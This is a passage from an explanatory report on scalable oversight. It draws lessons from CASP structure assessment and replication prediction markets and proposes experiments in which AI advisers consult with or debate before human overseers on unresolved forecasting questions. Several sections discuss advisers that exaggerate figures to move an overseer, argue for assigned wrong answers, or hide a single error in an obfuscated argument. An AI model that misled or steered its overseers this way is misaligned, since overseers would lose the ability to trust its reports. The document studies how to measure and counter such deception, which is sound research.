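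The independent estimators did no better than choosing by AlphaFold2's own confidence, which simply defers to the predictor. Many of the more successful entrants used AlphaFold2's confidence figures or slight modifications of them. This fits earlier rounds, in which predictors' own estimates for single proteins were consistently more reliable than outside ones. CASP (2024) had already closed its general category for outside estimates of single proteins for that reason, and in 2026 the organisers also removed single proteins from the outside estimators' remaining work.

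CASP shows that self-assessment can be better than outside scrutiny when developers build it to match a measured result. AlphaFold2's developers, for example, designed it to predict the LDDT score that its own structures would receive. A chat model whose training rewarded answers that people liked may sound confident for other reasons, so overseers shouldn't take CASP as grounds for trusting every adviser's stated confidence. CASP also doesn't test an adviser that gains from misleading anyone.

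Estimators did worse on complexes. For most targets, at least one picked a structure whose interfaces were close to the best available, but no single estimator did so consistently, so someone who had to choose before the answer was known couldn't have known which one to follow. A simple consensus method, which rates a structure by its average similarity to all the other entries, had a median loss of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best entrant, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse.

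Consensus has limits as a form of oversight. Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues note in *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* (2025) that outside the contest people rarely have many structures from different methods to compare. Agreement is also misleading when everyone makes the same mistake, as with the ten safety papers. Most of the 2024 entrants used some version of AlphaFold, so they could share its errors.

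MIEnsembles-Server, which ranked first for the overall shape of complexes, instead generated its own structures and rated the entries largely by their similarity to them. On one target, its five reference structures all scored at least 0.94 out of 1 against the true structure. Its ratings correlated at 0.99 with the entries' true scores, and the entry it rated highest scored only 0.011 below the best one. This method works while the estimator can predict structures about as well as the groups it is checking, but scalable oversight is meant for cases in which the overseer can't.

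Success on one kind of target didn't guarantee success on another. An estimator from the MULTICOM group ranked first at selecting structures for complexes of identical proteins but 21st for complexes of different proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the ranking of structures a persistent weakness across most groups. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in AI coding agents, which were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

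Better methods for judging predictions would be useful even if predictors stopped improving. CASP16 included a set of targets in which small molecules, many of them relevant to drug design, bind to proteins. For almost every one of these targets, at least one group submitted an accurate structure, but most individual methods failed on a substantial number of them. A reliable method for estimating accuracy could have picked out the good structures.

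CASP can't show which kind of help an overseer should get. The estimators receive a structure but no arguments for it, so the contest doesn't compare debate with consultancy or measure how much advice helps.

### What the design needs

Each round depends on laboratories that happen to be close to finishing suitable structures. The first sixteen rounds used 1,300 targets, or about 80 per round, and the supply is getting harder to maintain because the organisers no longer learn much from easy proteins. Their rule of thumb for 2026 was that a structure AlphaFold3 can already predict well probably isn't worth including. Harder targets suit a test of oversight, which needs an adviser that makes mistakes, but they complicate comparisons between rounds. If the targets become harder as the predictors improve, scores may stay flat.

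The field also had to agree on what counts as a close prediction, which isn't necessary for interest-rate forecasts. For years CASP asked predictors to estimate how far each part of their predicted structure was from its true position. That distance depends on how the assessor lays the predicted structure over the true one, so in 2022 CASP adopted predicted LDDT, which avoids much of the problem. For the 2024 round, the organisers cut their evaluation tools in the existing categories from more than 30 to 20.

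Laboratories already know some of the answers in CASP before entrants make their predictions, because they may nominate structures that they have deposited in the Protein Data Bank and placed on hold. In 2024 the organisers first released 30 of the 40 protein complexes without stating how many copies of each protein they contained, then supplied the numbers two weeks later. The laboratories evidently knew at least that part of the answer while the entrants were working. Secrecy therefore depends on the laboratories' discretion as well as on the deadline for entries.

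Even without a leak, early knowledge can affect a test through the choice of targets. A laboratory that has already solved a structure can compare it with AlphaFold3's prediction and offer it to CASP because the prediction is wrong. Estimators who know the organisers' rule of thumb then have a reason to distrust AlphaFold3 on every target, and an overseer in ordinary use wouldn't have that reason. Nobody could select interest-rate questions this way.

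## What do replication markets show about judging claims before the evidence arrives?

People who forecast whether a study will replicate read a paper written to make the best case for its conclusion, whereas CASP's estimators rate a protein structure without hearing any argument for it. The forecasters are like an overseer with a single adviser, except that they can't ask questions. Large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed only about half of the claims they tested, so a forecaster who believed every paper would do about as well as chance.

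### One trade in numbers

A replication market is a prediction market on whether a replication will succeed. Success usually means that the new data show an effect in the original direction, strong enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. A program called a market maker always offers to trade, so nobody has to wait for a partner, and it raises the price as people buy. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the formula for contracts that pay 100 points:

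$$\text{price} = 100 \times \frac{e^{s/b}}{e^{s/b} + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the number of contracts the market maker has sold, minus any it has bought back, and $b$, set to 50, controls how slowly the price moves.

At the start $s$ is zero and the price is 50. Suppose a trader reads the paper, decides that the claim has a 70% chance of replicating, and buys 40 contracts. The price climbs to 69 along the way, so the contracts cost about 60 points each, or 2,390 in total. If the claim replicates, the trader collects 4,000 points and gains 1,610. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 2,390. By the trader's own estimate the purchase is worth

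$$0.7 \times 1{,}610 - 0.3 \times 2{,}390 = 410$$

points. Buying much more would be pointless, since the next contract costs 69 points and the trader values it at 70. Someone who thinks the chance is only 55% can now profit by betting the other way, which pushes the price back down.

The gain of 1,610 equals $5{,}000 \times \ln(0.69/0.50)$, and the loss equals $5{,}000 \times \ln(0.31/0.50)$. A trader who holds the contracts until they resolve therefore earns in proportion to how much the trade improved the market's logarithmic score. Agreeing with a price that is already right earns nothing. The market thus rewards what a person adds to the existing forecast, much as an experimenter would when measuring an overseer's contribution.

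### From a proposal to 103 replications

The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions in the 1990s, and other researchers later tried it in the laboratory. Between 2012 and 2018, forecasters traded on the outcomes of four large replication projects. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results. Participants first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded for 10 days to two weeks. A final price or average survey answer of at least 50% counted as a prediction that the claim would replicate.

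| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics journals, 2011–2014 | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
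| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The gap between 73% and 66% could be due to chance. The markets did significantly better than the surveys when Gordon and colleagues measured the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. But exaggerated forecasts can score better on that measure, and the market prices were more extreme than the survey averages.

Traders were mostly too optimistic. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed. One would expect this from readers who see only the authors' case for a finding, although some of the failures may have been due to flaws in the replications.

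A much simpler method predicted replication about as well as the markets did. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a low p-value is a rough sign of strong evidence. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest only 28% of the time. These percentages imply that someone who predicted replication only for findings in the first group would also have been right about 73% of the time. The market prices contained more information than this rule, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the rule (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Still, before crediting overseers with judgment, an experimenter should check how well a similarly simple rule would have scored.

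Twardy (2021), who led a later market project, thought 80–90% accuracy should be possible. The traders in the four projects had no feedback to learn from. Simple statistical models also did nearly as well as the markets while making different predictions, so combining the two looked promising.

Newer results haven't clearly reached that range. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets for well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, but with only 28 findings the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. The team also hadn't committed to an analysis in advance. The overestimate of 13 percentage points is more convincing than the correlation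 because it nearly matches the 14 points in the pooled data.

Markets may also work less well when traders have no earlier result to consult. Viganola and colleagues asked researchers to bet on 22 hypotheses that applied established theories to a new experiment, an online game about innovation in groups. Neither the markets nor the surveys predicted the results well. This is weak evidence because it comes from 39 traders and 22 outcomes in one experiment. But forecasting new experiments is closer than forecasting replications to what AI research agents would need from an overseer.

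### Three thousand claims and 37 answers

The largest test came from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two teams judged 3,000 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while the other team used structured group discussion, which the University of Melbourne's *repliCATS* page describes. Each participant read the paper and privately wrote down a probability that the claim would replicate, with reasons. The group then saw and discussed everyone's answers, and each person privately gave a revised probability. The organisers combined these into one forecast.

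*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reported the results in 2026. High-powered replications were available for only 37 of the claims. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC measures discrimination, or how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a claim that replicated than to one that didn't, across all such pairs. An AUC of 0.76 therefore means that about 76% of the pairs were in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding ten points to every forecast wouldn't change the ranking, so AUC can't reveal the overoptimism that the earlier markets showed.

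The markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two claims. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) instead quotes the best-performing measure for each method, which gives 76% and 78%. Picking the best measure after seeing the outcomes flatters both. Even taken at face value, an accuracy of 76% on 37 claims has a 95% margin of error of

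$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{37}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points. The true accuracy could be 62%, which would be a modest improvement on guessing, or 90%, which would be excellent. The result can't establish whether either method reached the accuracy that Twardy had hoped for, or which of the two is better.

### Does experience help?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a related study within SCORE, compared beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with more experienced judges, mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers. Both groups used the discussion method on 100 claims from papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. Replicators then ran tests with adequate statistical power on 29 of the claims.

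In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners classified 69% of claims correctly on average after discussion, and experienced judges 61%. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The two groups were practically equal on the other accuracy measure, the distance between forecast and outcome. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was only 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced judges, and either could be due to chance. Both groups' average forecasts were close to the actual replication rate, but they showed little ability to tell which claims would replicate.

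After discussion, the beginners revised their probabilities more than the experienced judges did and ended up with narrower ranges around them, which suggests greater confidence. The experienced judges' forecasts correlated more strongly with those of a separate prediction market on the same claims (0.68, against 0.35 for the beginners). Using agreement with the market as a stand-in for accuracy would have made the experienced judges look clearly better, but they had no such advantage when the forecasts were compared with the outcomes.

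The experienced judges knew more about research methods and statistics, but few of them knew the subjects, which ranged from Italian lockdown humour to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a specialist would do on claims in their own field, and expertise may still be useful to an overseer.

### Predictions by machines

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which used techniques such as simulated markets of trading programs and analysis of a paper's reported statistics. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that none could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Few replication outcomes were available, so the developers had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems reproduced the overall spread of human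 judgments moderately well, but a system that imitates judges can produce plausible-looking probabilities without being able to identify the claims that won't replicate. The systems' methods differ from those of current chat models, so we can't infer from this failure how a 2026 model would do.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated methods, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received data from past replications and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The organisers judged each team by its best-performing model, which again makes the results look somewhat better than if teams had to name one model in advance.

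| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, highest-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth of claims | – | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, which began in 2025, no team did better than it would have by answering 50% to everything. For round 2, the organisers released the first round's outcomes, which teams could use as training data, and every team beat that baseline. The improvement came from both calibration and discrimination.

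In round 3 the claims came from a project on health behaviour rather than SCORE. The models could still distinguish better claims from worse ones, but their calibration worsened, especially for the claims they rated most likely to replicate. The Center for Open Science suggests that calibration may have contributed more to the decline than discrimination did. One possible cause is that teams had learned to expect the higher replication rates of the first two rounds. If this made every forecast nine points too high, it would add $0.09^2$, or about 0.008, to the Brier score.

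The loss of discrimination may matter as much. The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated claims narrowed from 45 points to 32. Because the Brier score depends on squared differences, those two groups' contribution to discrimination roughly halved, from about 0.020 to 0.010. With 41 claims, each model's highest-rated fifth contains only about eight, so the split between the two causes is uncertain. A model or person with a good record in one field may need to be tested on new outcomes before overseers can trust their probabilities in another. The organisers want models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before they treat automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research.

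People and programs can also trade in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets from April 2023 in which researchers traded alongside programs trained on 402 past replications. It concludes that these hybrid markets mostly matched or outperformed markets of programs alone, measured by absolute distance from the outcome. However, the final prices it lists for 30 claims show that the programs alone predicted "replicates" every time and were right on 17, while the hybrid markets were right on 16. Brier scores calculated from these prices are about 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the hybrids, so neither did appreciably better than answering 50% throughout.

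### Paying on a random few

SCORE's organisers knew from the start that no one would try to replicate most of the 3,000 claims. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) expected about 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data. They saw that traders who could guess which claims would be tested would neglect the rest, because bets on untested claims never pay out.

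An experimenter can avoid this by drawing the claims to be tested at random, after everyone has given their forecasts. Suppose an overseer judges 3,000 claims and the experimenter will test 100 of them. Each claim has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the draw, and the experimenter pays the overseer by Brier score on the claims that are. If the overseer believes a claim has probability $p$ of replicating and reports $q$, the expected penalty is

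$$\frac{1}{30}\left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right].$$

The factor of 1/30 reduces the penalty but leaves its lowest point at $q = p$. The overseer therefore does best by being honest about all 3,000 claims, including the 2,900 that nobody will check. If the overseer knew that a claim was not in the draw, the factor would be zero and every answer would receive the same penalty.

An incentive to be honest may still be too weak to make people work hard. In their survey, Viganola and colleagues paid one randomly chosen person up to $100, depending on how accurate that person's forecast was on one randomly chosen hypothesis out of 22. Among the 39 people who traded, each forecast had a 1 in 858 chance of being chosen. A ten-point error would have reduced the payment for a chosen forecast by one dollar, so the expected loss was about a tenth of a cent. An experimenter who tests one claim in 30 can make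 up for this by multiplying payments by 30. Expected pay is then the same as if every claim were tested, and the experimenter saves money by running fewer replications, but each overseer's pay depends much more on luck. Chakravorti and colleagues used a milder form of random payment, in which traders kept their money from one of five markets and learned which one only after trading closed.

Testing the claims that look most doubtful would often be more useful, but then the judges' forecasts affect which claims get tested. An overseer paid only on low-rated claims could escape scrutiny by rating everything highly. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried a solution on 41 studies. They announced that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn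 at random from the remaining 17. A study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance of being tested, so a bet on it paid 8.5 times as much if the study was drawn, to compensate traders for the bets that would never pay out. Without the random draw, traders would have had no reason to bet on a study they expected to finish in the middle. The prices were informative, since ten of the top 12 studies replicated and only four of the bottom 12 did.

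A developer that can rerun only a few of its AI agents' experiments could do something similar. Reviewers would judge every experiment, and a random draw would then decide which ones to rerun. This works only if a rerun could settle each claim and every claim has some chance of selection. The second condition is hard to meet in practice. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE's organisers sampled papers at random but could replicate only those for which they found willing researchers and enough resources. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of the completed replications, so a trader who understood these constraints could have guessed that psychology claims were more likely to be replicated.

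A random draw also doesn't make the measured accuracy more precise, because precision depends on the number of claims tested, regardless of how many the overseers judge. Reducing the margin of error on a 76% accuracy from 14 points to five would take about 280 replications, more than seven times as many as SCORE had for its forecasts. The Replication Markets team also planned to pay judges based on other judges' answers, which requires no replications.

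### When the replication is wrong

A replication doesn't settle whether a claim is true in the way that a central bank's decision settles whether it cut interest rates. The new study may be too small to detect a real effect, or may differ from the original in a way that matters. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In SCORE's replication study, 49% of the 164 papers held up by the usual standard, a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Across 13 standards, the figure ranged from 29% to 75%. The most lenient standard combined the new data with the original data, so the original result counted toward its own confirmation. The strictest required the original effect size to fall within the replication's margin of error. Experimenters therefore have to choose the standard before overseers make their judgments.

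Even with a fixed standard, replications with low statistical power can make accurate judges score poorly. The first two projects in Gordon and colleagues' analysis used samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one. But replications typically find effects about half as large, and the chance of detecting a true effect of that size is only about 37%. Suppose half of all claims are true, with effects of that smaller size, and the other half are false. About 39% of the failed replications would then concern true claims. An overseer who knew which claims were true, and predicted that only those would replicate, would be right 67% of the time.

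The markets' record is consistent with this problem. They were right on 39 of 58 findings (67%) in the first two projects and on 36 of 45 (80%) in the two with more powerful replications. The difference could be due to chance or to the different fields the projects covered. But if low power explains part of it, some of the traders' apparent errors were actually wrong replication results. Larger replications give more reliable answers, but an experimenter with a fixed budget can run fewer of them.

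## How would an oversight experiment on unresolved questions be run?

Nobody in CASP or the replication markets had an AI adviser to question, so their results can't show which kind of AI help makes people better judges. To show this, an experiment has to control what each overseer sees and lock every judgment before the outcomes are known. The following illustrative protocol combines steps from several published designs and applies them to the question of whether the European Central Bank will cut its deposit rate before 1 February 2027.

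| Date | Step | The interest-rate question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Experimenters write questions with exact rules for resolving them, and reject poor ones | A "cut" is any reduction the bank announces by 31 January |
| 1 November | They freeze the information by saving a file of evidence, the adviser's own forecast and any reference forecasts | Inflation figures, the bank's statements and the adviser's 80% |
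| 2–3 November | Overseers read the file and forecast alone | 55% |
| Same session | A random draw decides which kind of help each overseer gets | An adviser argues that a cut is coming |
| Same session | Overseers forecast again | 68% |
| 4 November | Experimenters lock the forecasts, transcripts and analysis plan by depositing copies with an outside archive | |
| Until 31 January | Everyone waits | |
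| February | People who haven't seen the forecasts record the outcome, and the experimenters score both forecasts | 0.20 then 0.10 after a cut; 0.30 then 0.46 after no cut |

Locking the questions and the measure before the outcomes are known prevents researchers from quietly dropping questions or changing the measure afterward. One question provides almost no evidence, so the experiment would need hundreds.

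### Writing and screening the questions

Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, so Bosse and colleagues gave the job to AI agents with web access. The agents started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rated the drafts, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating for quality, clarity and how surely an AI agent could resolve them. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine. Web access was important because models without it wrote plausible questions on false premises, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its date had already slipped to 2026.

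A person should still check the questions that remain. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of them accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A person may also notice when a whole group of questions is too easy. Bosse and colleagues found that questions about whether a big institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". An overseer who knew this could do well on such questions without weighing anyone's argument.

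### Freezing the evidence

Overseers who forecast later than others may do better only because they have seen more news. Bosse and colleagues avoided this with AI forecasters by storing research in late October 2025 and having the models forecast from it, with a prompt that gave the research date as the current date. They could therefore test Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, on the same evidence as GPT-5. Human overseers can't ignore news they have already seen, so they all have to finish within a few days.

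Experimenters must also decide whether the adviser gets more evidence than the overseer. If only the adviser can search the web, part of the gain from advice will come from facts it passes on, which makes the experiment a weaker test of whether the overseer can judge an argument. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which AI models acted as overseers, the overseers answered better with debate than unaided when the advisers had a text the overseers couldn't read. When both had the same information, the results were mixed.

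Giving everyone the same file is therefore the stricter test. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI forecasts of college basketball games by preparing scouting reports on every team before the tournament began. For a second set of questions, from Metaculus, the AI ran separate web searches for each forecast, so two forecasts could differ only because the searches found different pages.

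### Recording the first forecast

If participants make a forecast both before and after receiving advice, researchers can measure how the advice changed it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used this design in experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and then answered again. In a forecasting experiment, a single probability serves as both the answer and the confidence rating.

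People may also improve just by thinking about a question twice. Overseers without an adviser should therefore reread the file for as long as the others spend with their adviser, and then forecast again. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy. Part of this difference may be because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. A group that answered twice without any advice would have helped separate these effects.

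Stating a first forecast might also make people reluctant to change it. Experimenters can check for this by having a small extra group see the advice before making any forecast.

AI models are cheaper overseers than people, but results from them may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave AI overseers no comparable benefit in most settings. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI overseers given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. An experimenter who wants to know how people will do needs at least some human overseers.

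### Four kinds of help

| Condition | What earns the adviser a reward | What the condition reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | How much overseers improve by thinking again |
| Helpful adviser | The overseer's accuracy | How much of its knowledge an adviser can pass on |
| Assigned adviser | Moving the overseer towards a side chosen by coin toss | Whether overseers resist a bad case |
| Debate | Moving the overseer towards its own side, against an opponent | Whether an opponent helps them resist |

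Band, Li and colleagues (2024) show how to reward an adviser for its reader's accuracy in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, to write paragraphs that stated how confident it was in its claims. A reader then forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so the model did best when the reader's probabilities were as accurate as possible. The questions already had answers, so the researchers could calculate the reward immediately. With unresolved questions the reward would take months, so experimenters would more likely state the goal in the adviser's instructions than train the adviser to pursue it.

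An adviser with this goal may still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it believes a cut is 70% likely and expects the overseer, who is at 55%, to move only halfway towards any figure it gives. It then has to say 85% to bring the overseer to 70%. Because the reward depends on the overseer's final forecast, it encourages the adviser to report its own forecast accurately only if the overseer adopts the adviser's figures unchanged. Experimenters can detect exaggeration by comparing the figure the adviser gives the overseer with the adviser's forecast they saved at the freeze.

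*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) has the closest published design to the assigned-adviser condition. People took a ten-question quiz that mixed trivia, common illusions and forecasting questions, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, a random draw decided whether the partner would argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. For an unresolved question, the draw has to be between "yes" and "no" instead.

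The result depends partly on whether overseers know that a coin toss decided the adviser's side. If they know, they should judge only the argument, since the adviser's choice of side is not evidence. If they don't, they may reasonably assume that the adviser believes what it is arguing. Liu and colleagues told participants only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

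Overseers also carry suspicion from one question to the next. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions 60% of the time, down from 73%. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having each person judge only one debate, which requires many more people. An experiment with fewer people could give each overseer several questions in random order and check whether the effect of advice changes from earlier questions to later ones.

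For the debate condition, experimenters could copy Carro and colleagues' format. Both advisers wrote at the same time and had three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers also prepared a second version of every debate with the order of the arguments reversed. They avoided alternating turns because earlier work had found that alternation could favour whoever spoke second.

An adviser may be arguing against its own belief even when its side turns out to be right. The adviser in the interest-rate example believes a cut is 80% likely, so it doubts its own case when the coin assigns it to "no cut". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as an honest opponent argues for the right one. If experimenters save the adviser's forecast before the toss, they can separately analyse the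 cases where it argued against its belief.

### Why one adviser has to mislead

An experiment with only helpful advisers can't distinguish a discerning overseer from a gullible one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a method in which the adviser picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this overseer would be right just as often.

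Overall accuracy can also hide both the help and the harm an adviser does. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people got 70% of the answers right working alone, 82% when Claude argued for the correct answer, and 55% when it argued for the incorrect one. The last two figures average about 69%, so anyone looking only at overall accuracy would conclude that Claude made almost no difference.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the adviser's incentive instead. Let $p_T$ be the probability that an overseer gives to the true answer after an adviser has argued for it. Let $p_F$ be the probability that another overseer gives to the false answer after an adviser has argued for that. The agent score difference is

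$$\ln p_T - \ln p_F.$$

If the first overseer believes the truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and the second believes the lying adviser with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. A positive difference means that advisers gain more by arguing for the truth. The difference is zero if an overseer believes every adviser equally, however accurate the advisers are.

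For a forecast, the measure has to wait for the outcome. Suppose one overseer ends at 72% for a cut after reading the case for it, while another ends at 60% for no cut after reading the case against. The difference will be +0.18 if the bank cuts its rate and −0.18 if it doesn't. If the true probability of a cut is 70%, the expected difference is

$$(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.18 \approx 0.07.$$

The factor in brackets is zero when the probability is 50%, because neither side has the better case. Questions near 50% therefore add only noise to this measure, so experimenters may want to favour questions on which the adviser's own forecast is far from 50%.

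The experiment also needs a comparison with the unaided overseer. An overseer who stayed at 55% for a cut whatever anyone argued would give 45% to no cut, for an expected difference of about 0.08. The single advisers' figure of 0.07 is positive but lower than this, so in this example they slightly reduced the incentive to argue for the better-supported side. In a debate, both advisers' arguments are in the same transcript, so the overseer's two probabilities must add up to 100%. If a debate moved overseers to 66% for a cut, they would give 34% to no cut, and the expected difference would be about 0.27.

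Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same order in a small test with 100 maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as the overseer. On a version of the measure based on Brier scores, with a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4, the overseer alone 1.24 and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Kenton and colleagues also found that when a single adviser chose its own side, AI overseers were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. The maths test instead assigned each model a side to argue. A model that misled people for its own reasons might do it differently, and an experiment with assigned sides wouldn't reveal how.

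### Debating a question that has no answer yet

In a debate about a story or an exam question, one adviser is right from the start, but in a debate about the interest rate, neither is right until the rate is set. If the best available evidence makes a cut 70% likely, the adviser arguing against it has the weaker case but will still be right 30% of the time. In those cases, an overseer who correctly preferred the stronger case will look mistaken, and a training system that rewards advisers by outcome will reward the weaker argument.

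One remedy is to have the advisers defend probabilities. Suppose one argues for 75% and the other for 50%, and experimenters score each figure with the Brier rule. If the true probability is 70%, the adviser with the better figure has an average advantage of

$$(0.50 - 0.70)^2 - (0.75 - 0.70)^2 = 0.0375.$$

The advisers no longer have to defend a certainty that neither believes, and the better estimate scores higher on average. It still scores lower whenever no cut comes, which happens 30% of the time. But an overseer who answers with the midpoint, 62.5%, will be only 7.5 points from the true probability. That is nearly as good as choosing the better adviser and requires no judgment of the arguments, so experimenters should check whether overseers beat the midpoint.

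Another remedy is to have the advisers debate claims that someone can check now. The adviser predicting a cut might claim that inflation fell in October, or that three members of the bank's council have called for lower rates. The overseer can verify these claims and penalise an adviser who invents evidence. But the advisers may agree on every fact and still disagree about what the facts imply for the bank's decision.

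An adviser can also choose sub-claims that hide its mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which one adviser breaks a question into many parts and answers only one wrongly, but neither adviser can feasibly find the error. The paper proposes that the opponent give each part a probability. If ten independent sub-claims each have a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 74%, so the opponent can doubt the conclusion without being able to refute any single step. This is a theoretical proposal for computational problems with definite answers, so it doesn't establish that the method would work for interest rates.

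It is also hard to know which sub-claims matter. Reber and colleagues asked AI models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on, then compared many forecasts to find the actual disagreements. The models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions before the events resolved. The predicted and actual disagreements overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. For one game, a model predicted a dispute over free throws, while one actual dispute was over how many turnovers a team had forced.

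On the Metaculus questions, the predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so missing information may explain part of the failure there. It doesn't explain the basketball result, because the predicting model saw the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. But the main forecasts came from small models, and larger ones may understand their own reasoning better. In the meantime, experimenters can find sub-claims by comparing many forecasts. Twelve forecasts were enough to find most of the disagreements on a Metaculus question, but new ones were still appearing after nine forecasts on the basketball games.

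The remaining option is to keep the yes-or-no debate and average the results over many questions. Suppose the better-supported side has a 70% chance of being right on each of 400 independent questions. An overseer who always recognises that side will be right about 280 times, while one who guesses will be right about 200 times. Chance typically moves either total by about ten, so the difference is clear. Averaging works for comparing methods, but it doesn't make the reward for any single debate more reliable.

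The simplest first experiment would have advisers argue for opposite sides while overseers give probabilities, then average the overseers' Brier scores over all the questions. Checking sub-claims could reveal early that a method rewards invented evidence, but a method that passes this check may still lead to poor forecasts.

### The share of the gap closed

A Brier score doesn't show how much of the adviser's knowledge reached the overseer. Experimenters can measure this as the share of the gap closed:

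$$\frac{\text{overseer alone} - \text{overseer with advice}}{\text{overseer alone} - \text{adviser's own forecast}}$$

Suppose overseers score 0.21 alone and 0.18 with advice, and the adviser's own forecasts score 0.15. The share is

$$\frac{0.21 - 0.18}{0.21 - 0.15} = 0.5,$$

so the advice gave overseers half the improvement they would have made by adopting the adviser's forecasts. All three scores come from the same questions, so the error due to chance cancels. If chance contributes 0.12 to each score, the avoidable errors are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, and the share is still half.

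Overseers who simply defer to the adviser close 100% of the gap, so a high share isn't evidence of good oversight. Overseers exceed 100% only if they correct some of the adviser's mistakes. Experimenters should also calculate the share for assigned advisers. If these advisers worsen the overseers' score from 0.21 to 0.33, the share is −200%. An oversight method with a share of 50% for helpful advisers and 0% for assigned ones would be safer than a method with shares of 100% and −200%.

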